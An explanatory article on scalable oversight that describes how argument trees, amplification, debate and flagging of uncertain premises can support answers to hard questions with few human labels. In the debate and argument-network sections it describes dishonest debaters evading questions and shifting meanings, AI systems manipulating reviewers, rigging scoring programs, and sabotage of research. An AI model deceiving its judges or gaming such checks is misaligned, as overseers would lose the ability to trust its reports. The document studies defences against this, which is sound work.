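# Answering hard questions with argument trees and a small number of human labels

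## What the method is and where its parts come from

Developers usually train AI models on human judgement. People write good answers for a model to imitate, or mark the better of two answers it gives, and training moves the model towards what they prefer. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and for some tasks they can't. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Human judgements may be far from the best choice, and learning from results instead means waiting ten years for each data point.

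A model can produce far more analysis of a hard question than anyone has time to read, but a person can't judge the conclusion without looking at the analysis behind it. The problem is how to make the conclusion trustworthy with only a few human answers.

One approach is to build an argument tree. The hard question or claim is at the root, and below it are smaller claims that together settle it. Each smaller claim can split again. A claim at the bottom, which someone judges directly, is called a leaf. The hope is that people who could never judge the root can still judge leaves, and that a modest number of their judgements, on well-chosen leaves, can support a conclusion that rests on much more reasoning than they have read.

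### The five steps

The method runs as a cycle.

1. Split. The model takes in a question and gives out an argument tree, with a combination rule at every branching. The combination rule turns the answers to sub-claims into the answer to the claim above them: "all must hold" is one such rule, "most must hold" another.
2. Flag. The model takes in its own tree and gives out a short list of key unknowns. A key unknown is a premise that the model cannot settle reliably and whose answer could change the answer at the root. A premise that leaves the model unsure but makes no difference higher up is not worth anybody's time.
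3. Ask. People take in the key unknowns, each with enough context to judge it separately, and give out answers. In the theory these people appear as a human oracle, a black box that one can question but not inspect. The word carries no promise that the answers are right.
4. Combine. A program takes in the human answers, together with the model's own answers to the other leaves, and applies the combination rules level by level until it gives out an answer at the root.
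5. Train. The developers take the completed trees as training data and get back a changed model, which then starts on new questions.

The quality of the answer at the root depends on the tree, the human answers, and how accurately the model identifies premises it can safely answer without a human. The flagging step accounts for most of the saving in human time. It also creates a good part of the risk, because nobody checks a premise that the model should have flagged but didn't.

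### An invented example

Suppose an empirical paper's main finding is that pupils who had a year of tutoring read better than pupils who had none, and the question is whether this finding is sound. It is sound if four conditions hold, and each condition has four leaves.

| Condition | Leaves |
|---|---|
| The test measured reading | It covers comprehension as well as speed; tutors did not rehearse its questions; the markers did not know which pupils had tutoring; nearly all pupils sat it |
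| The two groups were comparable | A lottery decided who got tutoring; scores were similar beforehand; few pupils left either group; the other pupils had no tutoring elsewhere |
| The analysis was right | The researchers followed the plan they had filed in advance; their code reproduces the reported figure; the margin of error allows for pupils sharing classrooms; leaving out a handful of pupils does not undo the result |
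| The finding goes no further than the results | The gain is large enough to matter in a classroom; nothing else that the tutored pupils received explains it; the pupils resemble those about whom the paper draws conclusions; the summary matches the body of the paper |

The tree has width four, because each claim that splits has four sub-claims, and depth two, because the splitting happens twice. The combination rule is "all must hold" throughout, so the finding holds only if all sixteen leaves are true.

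The leaves require different kinds of judgment. A model with access to the data can run the code and check whether it produces the reported figure. The paper may not say whether tutors rehearsed the test questions, and someone who knows the schools would be a better source. Whether the gain is large enough to matter in a classroom depends partly on one's values.

### Amplification and people who consult copies of themselves

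Most of the theory behind this method comes from two 2018 proposals, amplification and debate. Amplification answers a hard question by combining answers to easier sub-questions, then trains a model to give the combined answer directly. Christiano and colleagues write H for a human expert and X for the model. Given a question Q, H picks a sub-question and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of these rounds, H composes an answer to Q. H and the copies of X together are called Amplify^H(X), and X is trained to predict the answers they would give.

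At first X answers at random, so H has to work alone. X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X for parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. The team need not be efficient, because X has something to learn as long as H with several copies of X does somewhat better than one copy of X.

Paul Christiano's thought experiment in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes where this process would end if everything went well. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he could use the machine himself. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano offered HCH as his best precise account of "a human's enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

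Readers of the post asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes the question on unchanged, every copy does the same and no one does any work. The process finishes if each copy answers what it can and passes down only questions smaller than the one it received. Christiano agreed that without some ordering like this, more than one set of answers fits the definition, that some of them may be bad, and that excluding the bad ones takes further work. Argument trees have the same requirement, because a sub-claim as hard as its parent only moves the difficulty down a level.

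In another exchange under the post, one reader proposed a limited version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and may send ten questions to the next level. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version of this tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader doubted it, arguing that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. The full tree would take about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years for one person, so amplification needs a model to stand in for nearly all of the copies.

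The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues involved no people. They used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of H. One puzzle concerns a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 elements to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. The question is where a given element lands after many applications of the rule. To find where it lands after twelve, H asks where it lands after six, and then where the resulting element lands after six more. H can look up the result of a single application, and the look-up is always correct.

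On these puzzles, amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the true answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the puzzle. This supports the idea that guidance on how to split questions and combine answers can replace a much larger number of finished answers. However, the puzzles came with known, clean splits, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

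Another difference is that the expert here, H, chooses the sub-questions and combines the answers, whereas in the five-step cycle the model writes the tree and the human oracle judges some of the leaves.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrived at the proposal in *AI safety via debate* while trying to understand amplification better. Debate is a zero-sum training game between two agents, usually copies of one model. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

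"AI safety via debate" illustrates debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. A debater who switches to a new answer loses. If Alice abandons Alaska for Hawaii on her second turn, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

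The full case for any destination is a large tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained the logic in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. One debater has a tree in mind, and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a leaf without a flaw, the judge has reason to trust the whole tree. In the tutoring example, Alice would claim that the finding is sound, Bob would attack whichever of the sixteen leaves he thought weakest, and the judge would rule only on that leaf.

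One ruling can stand for sixteen only if Bob is good at finding weak leaves. As Barnes pointed out, a transcript that one side seems to have won is evidence only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. The claim is harder to defend for obfuscated arguments, where both sides may know that an argument is wrong somewhere but neither can find the wrong step.

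The original 2018 framework by Irving and colleagues assumed that an honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) uses debate as part of a structured argument that an AI research agent would not sabotage its company's work. The argument depends on four claims, one of which is that an agent good at the debate game is mostly honest. This is close to what Irving and colleagues had hoped for in 2018.

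The method draws on amplification and debate, which differ in who writes the tree. In amplification, a person or a model trained to imitate that person chooses the sub-questions, and independent copies of the answering model answer them. In debate, the debaters choose the sub-questions, and whoever gave the original answer keeps defending it at every level of the tree.

Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage over amplification when people would struggle to think of the revealing sub-question. If the judge in the holiday example can compare any two places, debate needs only two moves, in which Alice names a destination and Bob tries to name a better one. Amplification has to compare places in something like a knockout tournament, with more rounds as the list grows. They add that the advantage disappears if developers train the model that writes the sub-questions to expose the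 answering model's mistakes.

In the five-step cycle, the model writes the argument tree, and no opponent challenges it. If the model leaves out a condition that matters, the root can be wrong even if people answer every leaf correctly. To guard against this, developers have to add a critic.

### A method assembled from published parts

No known publication sets out all five steps. Amplification comes closest, since it includes splitting, combining and training, but it has no step in which the model marks the premises it cannot settle. Debate contributes the idea of focusing human attention on one disputed leaf. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* connects amplification and debate to factored cognition, a line of work by the research organisation Ought in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time.

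The published method closest to flagging is in *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023), where a language model answers a question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. A high-confidence answer goes back up the tree as a hint for the question above. Otherwise the model can generate sub-questions and try to answer those, down to a fixed depth. The confidence rating does some of what flagging requires, but the method doesn't send uncertain questions to a person.

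Researchers also continue to train on trees without people in the loop. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an agent can hand parts of its task to new instances of itself, which can delegate in turn up to a depth limit. The agent decides when to delegate, what to ask for and how to combine the results, and the developers train all the instances in the tree jointly. This current system includes splitting, combining and training, but it doesn't show where human answers would enter.

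### Argument networks, and the reviewer who is wrong without knowing it

A proposal called argument networks, posted on the online forum LessWrong, deals with that part more directly. A future AI system would lay out an entire argument as a network in which each node holds either one assumption or one small step of inference, with its premises and conclusion. Human reviewers would judge each node in isolation, preferably without knowing what the whole argument was about. If the network argued for a famous conjecture, for example, a reviewer would judge whether one conclusion follows from its premises, without giving an opinion on the conjecture.

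In practice, few people would review anything. Other systems would predict how particular reviewers would respond to a node, including their confidence and whether they would find the wording clear. A scoring program would turn these predictions into a score for the network. Developers could test the predictors by asking real people some of the same questions. The author acknowledged that such tests would expose people to material from a very capable system that might be trying to manipulate them.

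In the comments under *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), a post by the LessWrong writer johnswentworth, a critic objected that the proposal fails if people lack the expertise to answer the sub-questions, or even to realise that they lack it. The critic saw no built-in way to find out whether people were answering correctly, and no way to check that the system was asking the right questions.

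The author replied that the scheme would look for contradictions by having AI systems try to build high-scoring networks for both a claim and its negation. If both attempts succeed, the scoring program has what the author calls "wiggle room", and nobody should trust its scores. The author also expected that one could identify reliable judgements from information about the step, the reviewer and the reviewer's predicted confidence, without relying on people to assess their own ability.

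The critic answered that a scoring program can avoid contradictions without rewarding truth. The author agreed that consistency was necessary but not sufficient, and argued from simplicity instead. A short scoring program that is right almost everywhere and wrong about a few chosen things should be harder to write than one that is right throughout, so strict limits on the program's length would favour the one that is right throughout.

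The simplicity argument works best against a scoring program that an AI system has rigged, and is weaker against a mistake that the reviewers share. Suppose every reviewer of the tutoring paper wrongly believes that the reading test covers comprehension. A network in favour of the finding scores well and a network against it scores badly, so no contradiction appears. Irving and colleagues had already noted the same problem in debate. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge believes may be hard to beat. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which helps when the judges err independently but does little about a belief they all hold. They also suggest finding out which questions people cannot judge with confidence, which addresses the critic's complaint more directly.

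*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses debates written to specification to examine the worry about judges. A model writes each turn from a content plan, which sets the evidence and the conclusion, and a style plan, which sets only how the turn connects them. This separates what a debater claims from how it argues for the claim.

The author's remaining defence for argument networks is to test their conclusions against facts that people can check safely, such as experimental results or a program's output. That could catch the mistake about the reading test, if a network built on the same belief predicted how the pupils would do on a proper comprehension test and the prediction failed. It helps much less with a leaf such as whether the gain is large enough to matter in a classroom, because no later measurement is likely to prove the reviewers wrong about that.

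## Writing the tree: splitting a question into claims a person can check

In a usable split, people can judge each sub-claim separately, and their answers together settle the claim above. The second requirement is easy to overlook. The tutoring tree, for example, has no leaf on whether every pupil had the same time to finish the reading test.

### What a usable split needs

The most practical advice on wording comes from automated fact-checking, where one model breaks a sentence into sub-claims and a second checks each against evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five requirements. Each sub-claim should be as detailed as the checker can handle, but no more detailed than that. It should be possible to tell from evidence whether it is true. It should follow from the original sentence and add nothing. It should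 also make sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns. Together, the sub-claims should cover every checkable fact in the sentence.

The last requirement matters most when the checkers see only one leaf. They can't check "Few pupils left either group", because they don't know which groups are meant or how many pupils count as few. To make the claim usable, the writer would need to name the trial, give a limit such as 5% of pupils, and apply that limit to both tutored and untutored pupils.

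The other requirements carry over less well. A fact-checker separates facts that a sentence already contains, but the claim that a finding is sound doesn't contain the claim that the markers didn't know who had tutoring. The model has to add that from its knowledge of how studies go wrong, and may leave something out.

*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) takes three tests for this kind of argument from informal logic: relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. A premise is relevant if its truth makes a difference to the conclusion. For example, the presence of oxygen on earth is slightly relevant to whether birds can fly, since birds breathe it, but the fact that birds have wings is much more relevant. Premises are sufficient if together they give a reasonable person all the grounds needed to accept the conclusion. What counts as enough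 varies by subject, so no general formula can replace someone who knows the field.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a mathematical version in which the combination rule is a simple program that everyone agrees on before the debate starts. The program takes a claim, its sub-claims and a yes or no for each sub-claim, and either rejects the split or returns an answer to the claim. If it accepts the split and the answers to the sub-claims are correct, its answer to the claim must also be correct. It may reject valid splits that are hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. A model therefore can't defend an obscure split by arguing that it happens to be right.

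The tutoring tree meets this definition in only one direction. It requires a lottery for the two groups to be comparable, but researchers can sometimes get comparable groups by matching pupils on their earlier scores instead. In such a study, the "all must hold" rule would reject a sound comparison even if people answered every leaf correctly. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes the same problem in fact-checking, where a wrong split can produce a wrong verdict even when every sub-claim judgement is correct.

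Each split therefore needs its own judgement. The tutoring tree has sixteen leaves and five splits, one at the root and one under each condition, so it needs 21 judgements. To check a split, a person supposes that all the sub-claims are true and asks how likely the claim above is. Under "all must hold", the person also supposes that one sub-claim is false and asks whether the claim above then fails.

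### Three combination rules on one node

The claim that the two groups were comparable depends on four others. Suppose people are 90% confident that a lottery decided who got tutoring, 95% that scores were similar beforehand, 90% that few pupils left, and 80% that the other pupils had no tutoring elsewhere. The table shows what happens if we then learn that many pupils left, assuming the four claims are independent.

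| Rule | Result at first | Result if many pupils left |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 62% | 0% |
| Most must hold (at least three of four) | 94% | 68% |
| Weighted average (weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1) | 90% | 63% |

Under "all must hold", the chances multiply, so a claim can be doubtful even when each sub-claim is likely. If the root depends on sixteen independent leaves, each with a 95% chance of being true, it has only a 44% chance of being true. "Most must hold" allows some sub-claims to be false, but if their number is even, someone has to decide what happens in a tie.

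In *ToE* (2026), a system for checking claims, a language model breaks a claim into two to four sub-claims and gives each an importance weight, with the weights adding up to one. A separate network then passes scores up the tree, combining each claim's own score with those of its sub-claims.

Only "all must hold" gives a sensible result for this node. If many of the weakest readers gave up on tutoring, the pupils who stayed would look better than the untutored group even if the lottery was fair and tutoring had no effect. The other two rules still put the claim above 60%. The weighted result is an average score, not a probability that the groups were comparable, and someone would have to justify the weights.

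"Most must hold" suits interchangeable pieces of evidence. In an example from Li and colleagues, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If a debater claims that 50 out of 99 papers do, misjudging one of those 50 would reverse the result. Li and colleagues' rules let the opponent win by showing that a split is too sensitive to small errors.

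A model can use different rules at different branchings, but it should state each rule before anyone answers the leaves. Otherwise it could see three yeses and a no, then choose a rule to get a particular conclusion.

### Finding a split and checking one

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can answer hard questions using trees of easy ones. In the strong version, a person can find the tree. In the weak version, a good tree exists and a person can check it by judging each leaf, and by judging each split on the assumption that the answers below it are right.

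Amplification needs the strong version. Debate and the five-step cycle need only the weak one, since models write the trees, but both need a model that can find a good tree and has an incentive to present it. With unlimited computing power the difference would disappear, because one could generate every possible tree and have a person check each one, but this is impossible for real questions.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, think it plausible that much of what a model knows can be supported by an argument that people could follow one step at a time, even if the whole argument is very long. They add that this argument need not resemble the way the model reached its answer. A model that reached its answer by recognising a pattern would have to build a new argument for the people checking it.

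Some leaves also remain hard to judge however carefully the model splits the question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, which experts can disagree about. Splitting still helps as long as people find each part easier to judge correctly than the whole, but it is an open question whether they do in hard research on AI alignment.

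### Faults in human debates and their repairs

The best record of how splits go wrong under pressure comes from debates between people on short physics puzzles, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019 and describe in *Writeup*. In one, the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One expert honestly defended the right answer, another defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose. The aim was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour.

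The researchers replaced free text with structured rounds partly because debaters could evade questions. When the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, for example, the dishonest one pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. Judges lost track of which objections were still unanswered. In the structured rounds, both debaters state two to four short claims at the same time and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede or contest an objection, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round, which should concern something very narrow.

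Having each side argue for its own answer also helps when the question has been split badly. Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked those claims was stuck with that breakdown. This suggests that the five-step cycle should include a second tree, written to support the opposite answer, before people check the leaves of the first.

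Debates need a further rule for true claims with a misleading implication, because a debater who must pick one claim to attack won't find a false one. Barnes and Christiano add a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater can contest that question and explain why the claims don't support the conclusion. This serves the same purpose as checking whether the claims in a split settle the claim above them.

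Some statements are hard to call true or false. The standard example is "The King of France is bald", since France has no king. Asking the judge which of two answers to a question is better avoids this problem. Debaters also disagreed about what some of the puzzles meant, so the researchers let them put questions to a "question-definer", a person who explains the puzzle's wording without seeing the debate.

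Shifting meanings caused more trouble. In the debate about the floating ice, a debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't have to make water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and the honest side had too little space to explain the switch.

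Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to change what a statement meant after it is attacked. The system saves a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since been attacked. Barnes and colleagues let the opponent ask about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. A dishonest debater must then either settle on one meaning, which leaves a false claim to attack, or give contradictory answers.

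In their example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". When asked what "between" means, the saved copy says above 5 and up to 10. Only 7 is a prime in that range, so the claim is false. If the copy had included 5, the range would contain two primes, but the debater would have counted 5 twice, and the honest side could attack the split.

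With human debaters, a teammate who has read only as far as the original statement answers in place of the copy. In theory, if debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The method is simpler for a tree written by a single model. Developers can save the model as it was when it wrote the tree and ask that version what "comparable" meant, without telling it which leaf people doubt.

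Structured rounds created a new problem, looping. If chance decides which debater picks the next branch, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reaches anything a judge can settle. In Barnes and Christiano's solution, a debater gives up a small part of their score to pick the next branch. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends, and if both are, one of them is chosen at random.

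Probabilities need a different kind of scoring, called a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by stating what they believe. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. With a logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points over the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, the honest debater comes out ahead by about 0.09 points per claim.

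Separate probabilities can still mislead when claims depend on each other. An honest debater may know that two of the opponent's claims can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a 50% chance implies a 25% chance that both are true. The debater should instead give the second claim's probability assuming the first is true, which is zero here. The tutoring node also needs a conditional probability, because a fair lottery makes similar scores beforehand more likely, and multiplying 90% by 95% ignores this.

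None of these rules solves the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Ought's test with film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at Ought tested whether people who each see one step of a tree can together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a tree of sub-claims and supporting quotes. A second expert chose quotes to rebut each step.

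Judges never saw the review. At depth 0 they saw only the root claim. At depth 1 they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2 some judges saw the root claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought counts the quotes as a level, so its depth-2 trees split the root claim only once.

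At least four people judged each step. The researchers took a percentile of the judges' estimates, such as the median, and accepted the step if that value was above a threshold. They accepted the root claim only if every step passed, so the "all must hold" rule applied to the splits as well as the leaves.

The team built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgements, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. There were 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them at depth 2. The table gives results at the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. Ought's counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees.

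| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct overall | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The 69% accuracy at depth 2 is a modest gain over the 51% from calling every claim false. The gain also depends heavily on the settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, and separately for each depth. At depth 2 they used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so in effect the most sceptical judge of each step decided. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy falls to 55%.

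The experiment doesn't show that a second level helps. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is small, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees who were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees.

The errors in individual trees are more informative. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, rating most claims more than 50% likely to be true on average, even false ones. Ought looked more closely at one setting, where nine false claims passed. In eight of those trees the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight the steps were too complex.

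One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its political statement. Each sub-claim seemed to support the root claim, and the judges didn't notice that together they failed to establish it. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and there was no passage to quote for a missing link. Ought proposed allowing claims as rebuttals, but had not yet tried it.

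Twelve true claims failed at the same setting. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the trees contributed to eight of these failures. In six, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small tree. For example, a reviewer can make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence.

### How well language models split claims

People wrote Ought's trees, and several of the errors were in the writing. Current language models make few such errors when the parts of a claim are already in the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 sub-claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One was unfaithful to the original, 13 didn't make sense without context, and the model left out three claims.

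*VetScore* (2026), which describes a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 splits by hand and found faults in 11. Five changed the meaning slightly, three left a claim partly unsplit, two left a pronoun or similar reference unexplained, and one was uninformative. Correcting the splits changed the final scores very little. Coverage was lower in *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025), where another language model judged that the questions models wrote about a claim addressed about 89% of its known sub-claims.

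Splitting a question into steps is harder, and model size matters. In *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025), people rated the splits of 200 complex questions. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did about equally well, and one with 32 billion did clearly better. A similar check of 120 splits in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that strong open models usually produce usable splits, while weaker models do so less reliably.

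Splitting a claim into more pieces does not always make fact-checking more accurate. Magomere and colleagues trained a splitting model that wrote about eight sub-claims on average, compared with 23 for one existing method and fewer than two for another. Fact-checking with its splits scored about 72 out of 100, against about 66 for each of those methods, though the methods differed in more than the number of pieces. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the effect of splitting varies with the length of the claim and the strength of the checker. With human checkers, developers would have to find the right leaf size by testing leaves on the people who will answer them.

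The quality of the answers matters at least as much. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) uses real claims with hand-labelled sub-claims. Splitting the claims improved the verdicts when each sub-claim had its own evidence and reliable labels. It made no difference or made them worse when the labels were unreliable or the evidence was only loosely matched to the sub-claims.

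These results show that models can separate the facts in a sentence and word them clearly. They are weak evidence about the tutoring tree, because they don't show that a model asked whether a study is sound will think of every condition that matters.

### Leaving the combination to a program

Once a tree exists, a conventional program can work out what follows from it. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and uses a language model only for the wording. The program constructs every argument and counter-argument from a set of facts, assumptions and rules, then labels each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided. Some of the rules always hold, and others allow exceptions.

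Its main example is a legal dispute, *Popov v. Hayashi*, over who owned a baseball. One rule is that if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another rule cancels the first if his testimony is inconsistent and unconvincing. With simple combination rules like "all must hold", the model would have to write each such exception as a further sub-claim. The full case has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, from which the program builds 77 arguments.

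A user can add a rule in plain English. A language model translates it into a formal statement, and the program rejects the translation if it is malformed or refers to something that doesn't exist. The system gives up after three failures. A second model call looks for mismatches between the request and the translation, but its comments are only advice. The user then sees the rule as a sentence and in formal notation, and nothing changes until the user accepts it.

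With this separation, the same premises and rules always give the same conclusion, however persuasively a language model might argue for another. The user can also switch off an assumption and immediately see which conclusions would change. This would help in the flagging step, because a premise is not a key unknown if switching it off changes nothing at the root, at least while the other premises stay the same.

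The program can't check whether the rules are right. Bowers and colleagues note that the same English sentence can have more than one formal version, and that two runs may produce different ones. One run might reuse an existing statement where another creates a new one, which the program would treat as a separate fact. The user has to read the translation carefully to catch this, and the paper doesn't measure how often users do.

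The three labels also can't express that people think a leaf is 80% likely. *MArgE* (2025) uses scores between 0 and 1 instead. Several language models write trees of arguments for and against a claim, the system merges the trees, and each argument gets a score. A formal rule then adjusts each argument's score according to the arguments that support or attack that argument. The calculation is exact, but models supply the initial scores, so a badly judged leaf can still make the root's score wrong.

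## Choosing which premises to put to people

In the flagging step, the model looks for key unknowns, where it can't reliably predict the answer and the answer could change the root.

### Why a premise has to pass both tests

Choosing premises only by how unsure the model is about them can give people questions that no longer matter. Suppose the tutoring researchers' code turns out not to reproduce the figure they reported. The finding has then already failed under "all must hold", so nobody needs to check whether tutors rehearsed the test questions, even if the model is very unsure about it.

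Choosing premises by importance alone selects too many. Any of the sixteen leaves in the tutoring tree could change the root, so people would have to judge every one, including those that the model can check for itself.

The model can also misjudge a leaf's importance if it changes only that leaf, keeps the others at their most likely answers, and checks whether the root changes. Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three published studies are right, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right. Starting from three correct studies, changing any one still leaves two, so the root never changes. Yet the claim has a 22% chance of being false, and each study decides the result whenever exactly one of the other two is right, which happens 42% of the time. The model therefore has to try every reasonably likely combination of answers.

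### Which question to ask first

Suppose the model is 99% sure that each of twelve leaves in the tutoring tree is true, and less sure of the other four. If the leaves are independent, the finding has about a 27% chance of being sound. The table shows how one human answer would change that chance, assuming the answer is correct. A "no" to any leaf would reduce the chance to zero.

| Leaf | Chance it is true | Root after a "yes" | Expected fall in squared error |
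|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors did not rehearse the test questions | 60% | 45% | 0.048 |
| The gain is large enough to matter | 70% | 38% | 0.031 |
| The markers did not know who had tutoring | 80% | 34% | 0.018 |
| Nearly all pupils sat the test | 90% | 30% | 0.008 |
| Any one of the other twelve | 99% | 27% | 0.0007 |

The squared error is the square of the difference between the root's probability and the truth, which is 1 if the finding is sound and 0 if it isn't. Before anyone answers a question, the expected squared error is 0.196. Answering the question about rehearsal reduces it six times as much as answering the one about attendance, and 66 times as much as answering one about any of the twelve confident leaves.

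The order matters because people can stop at the first "no". If they start with the least likely leaf, they always answer one question, answer a second with probability 0.6, a third with probability 0.6 × 0.7, and a fourth with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, for an average of 2.36 questions. In the reverse order the average is 3.12, because the early questions are more likely to get a "yes", and people then have to answer the next one.

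When some questions take longer than others, the best order ranks them by the chance of a "no" divided by the time needed, highest first. Suppose the question about rehearsal has a 40% chance of a "no" and takes an hour of phone calls, while the question about the markers has a 20% chance and takes ten minutes. The markers should come first, because their chance of a "no" per minute is three times as high. When leaves depend on each other, an answer can also change the best order, so the model should recalculate after each one.

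Four "yes" answers raise the root's probability only to about 89%. The remaining doubt comes from the twelve leaves that nobody checked, each with a 1% chance of being false. To reach 95%, people would have to answer "yes" to seven more of them. The 89% also depends on the model's 99% estimate being right. If the leaves it rates at 99% are true only 95% of the time, the root's probability after four "yes" answers is 54%.

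### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to find doubtful leaves is to ask the model how likely each leaf is to be true. This is most useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance are true.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, a model was given a person's sex and an age they had already reached. It guessed the age at which they would die, then stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true chance from official life tables. For guesses within one year, models stated a 34.2% chance on average, when the true chance was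 9.6%. They were underconfident about guesses within twenty years, stating 80.5% against a true 92.0%.

This pattern is a problem for flagging because the model is most overconfident on the hard leaves where people's help is most useful. The newer models, which reason at length before answering, did better. Across the life-table questions, their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

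Michael and colleagues also found that the models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. People round in the same way. This hardly matters for a single question, but it matters a lot in a tree, where the probabilities of the leaves are multiplied together. If twelve leaves each have a 99% chance of being true, their joint chance is 89%, but a model that rounds them all to 95% or all to 100% would put it at 54% or 100%.

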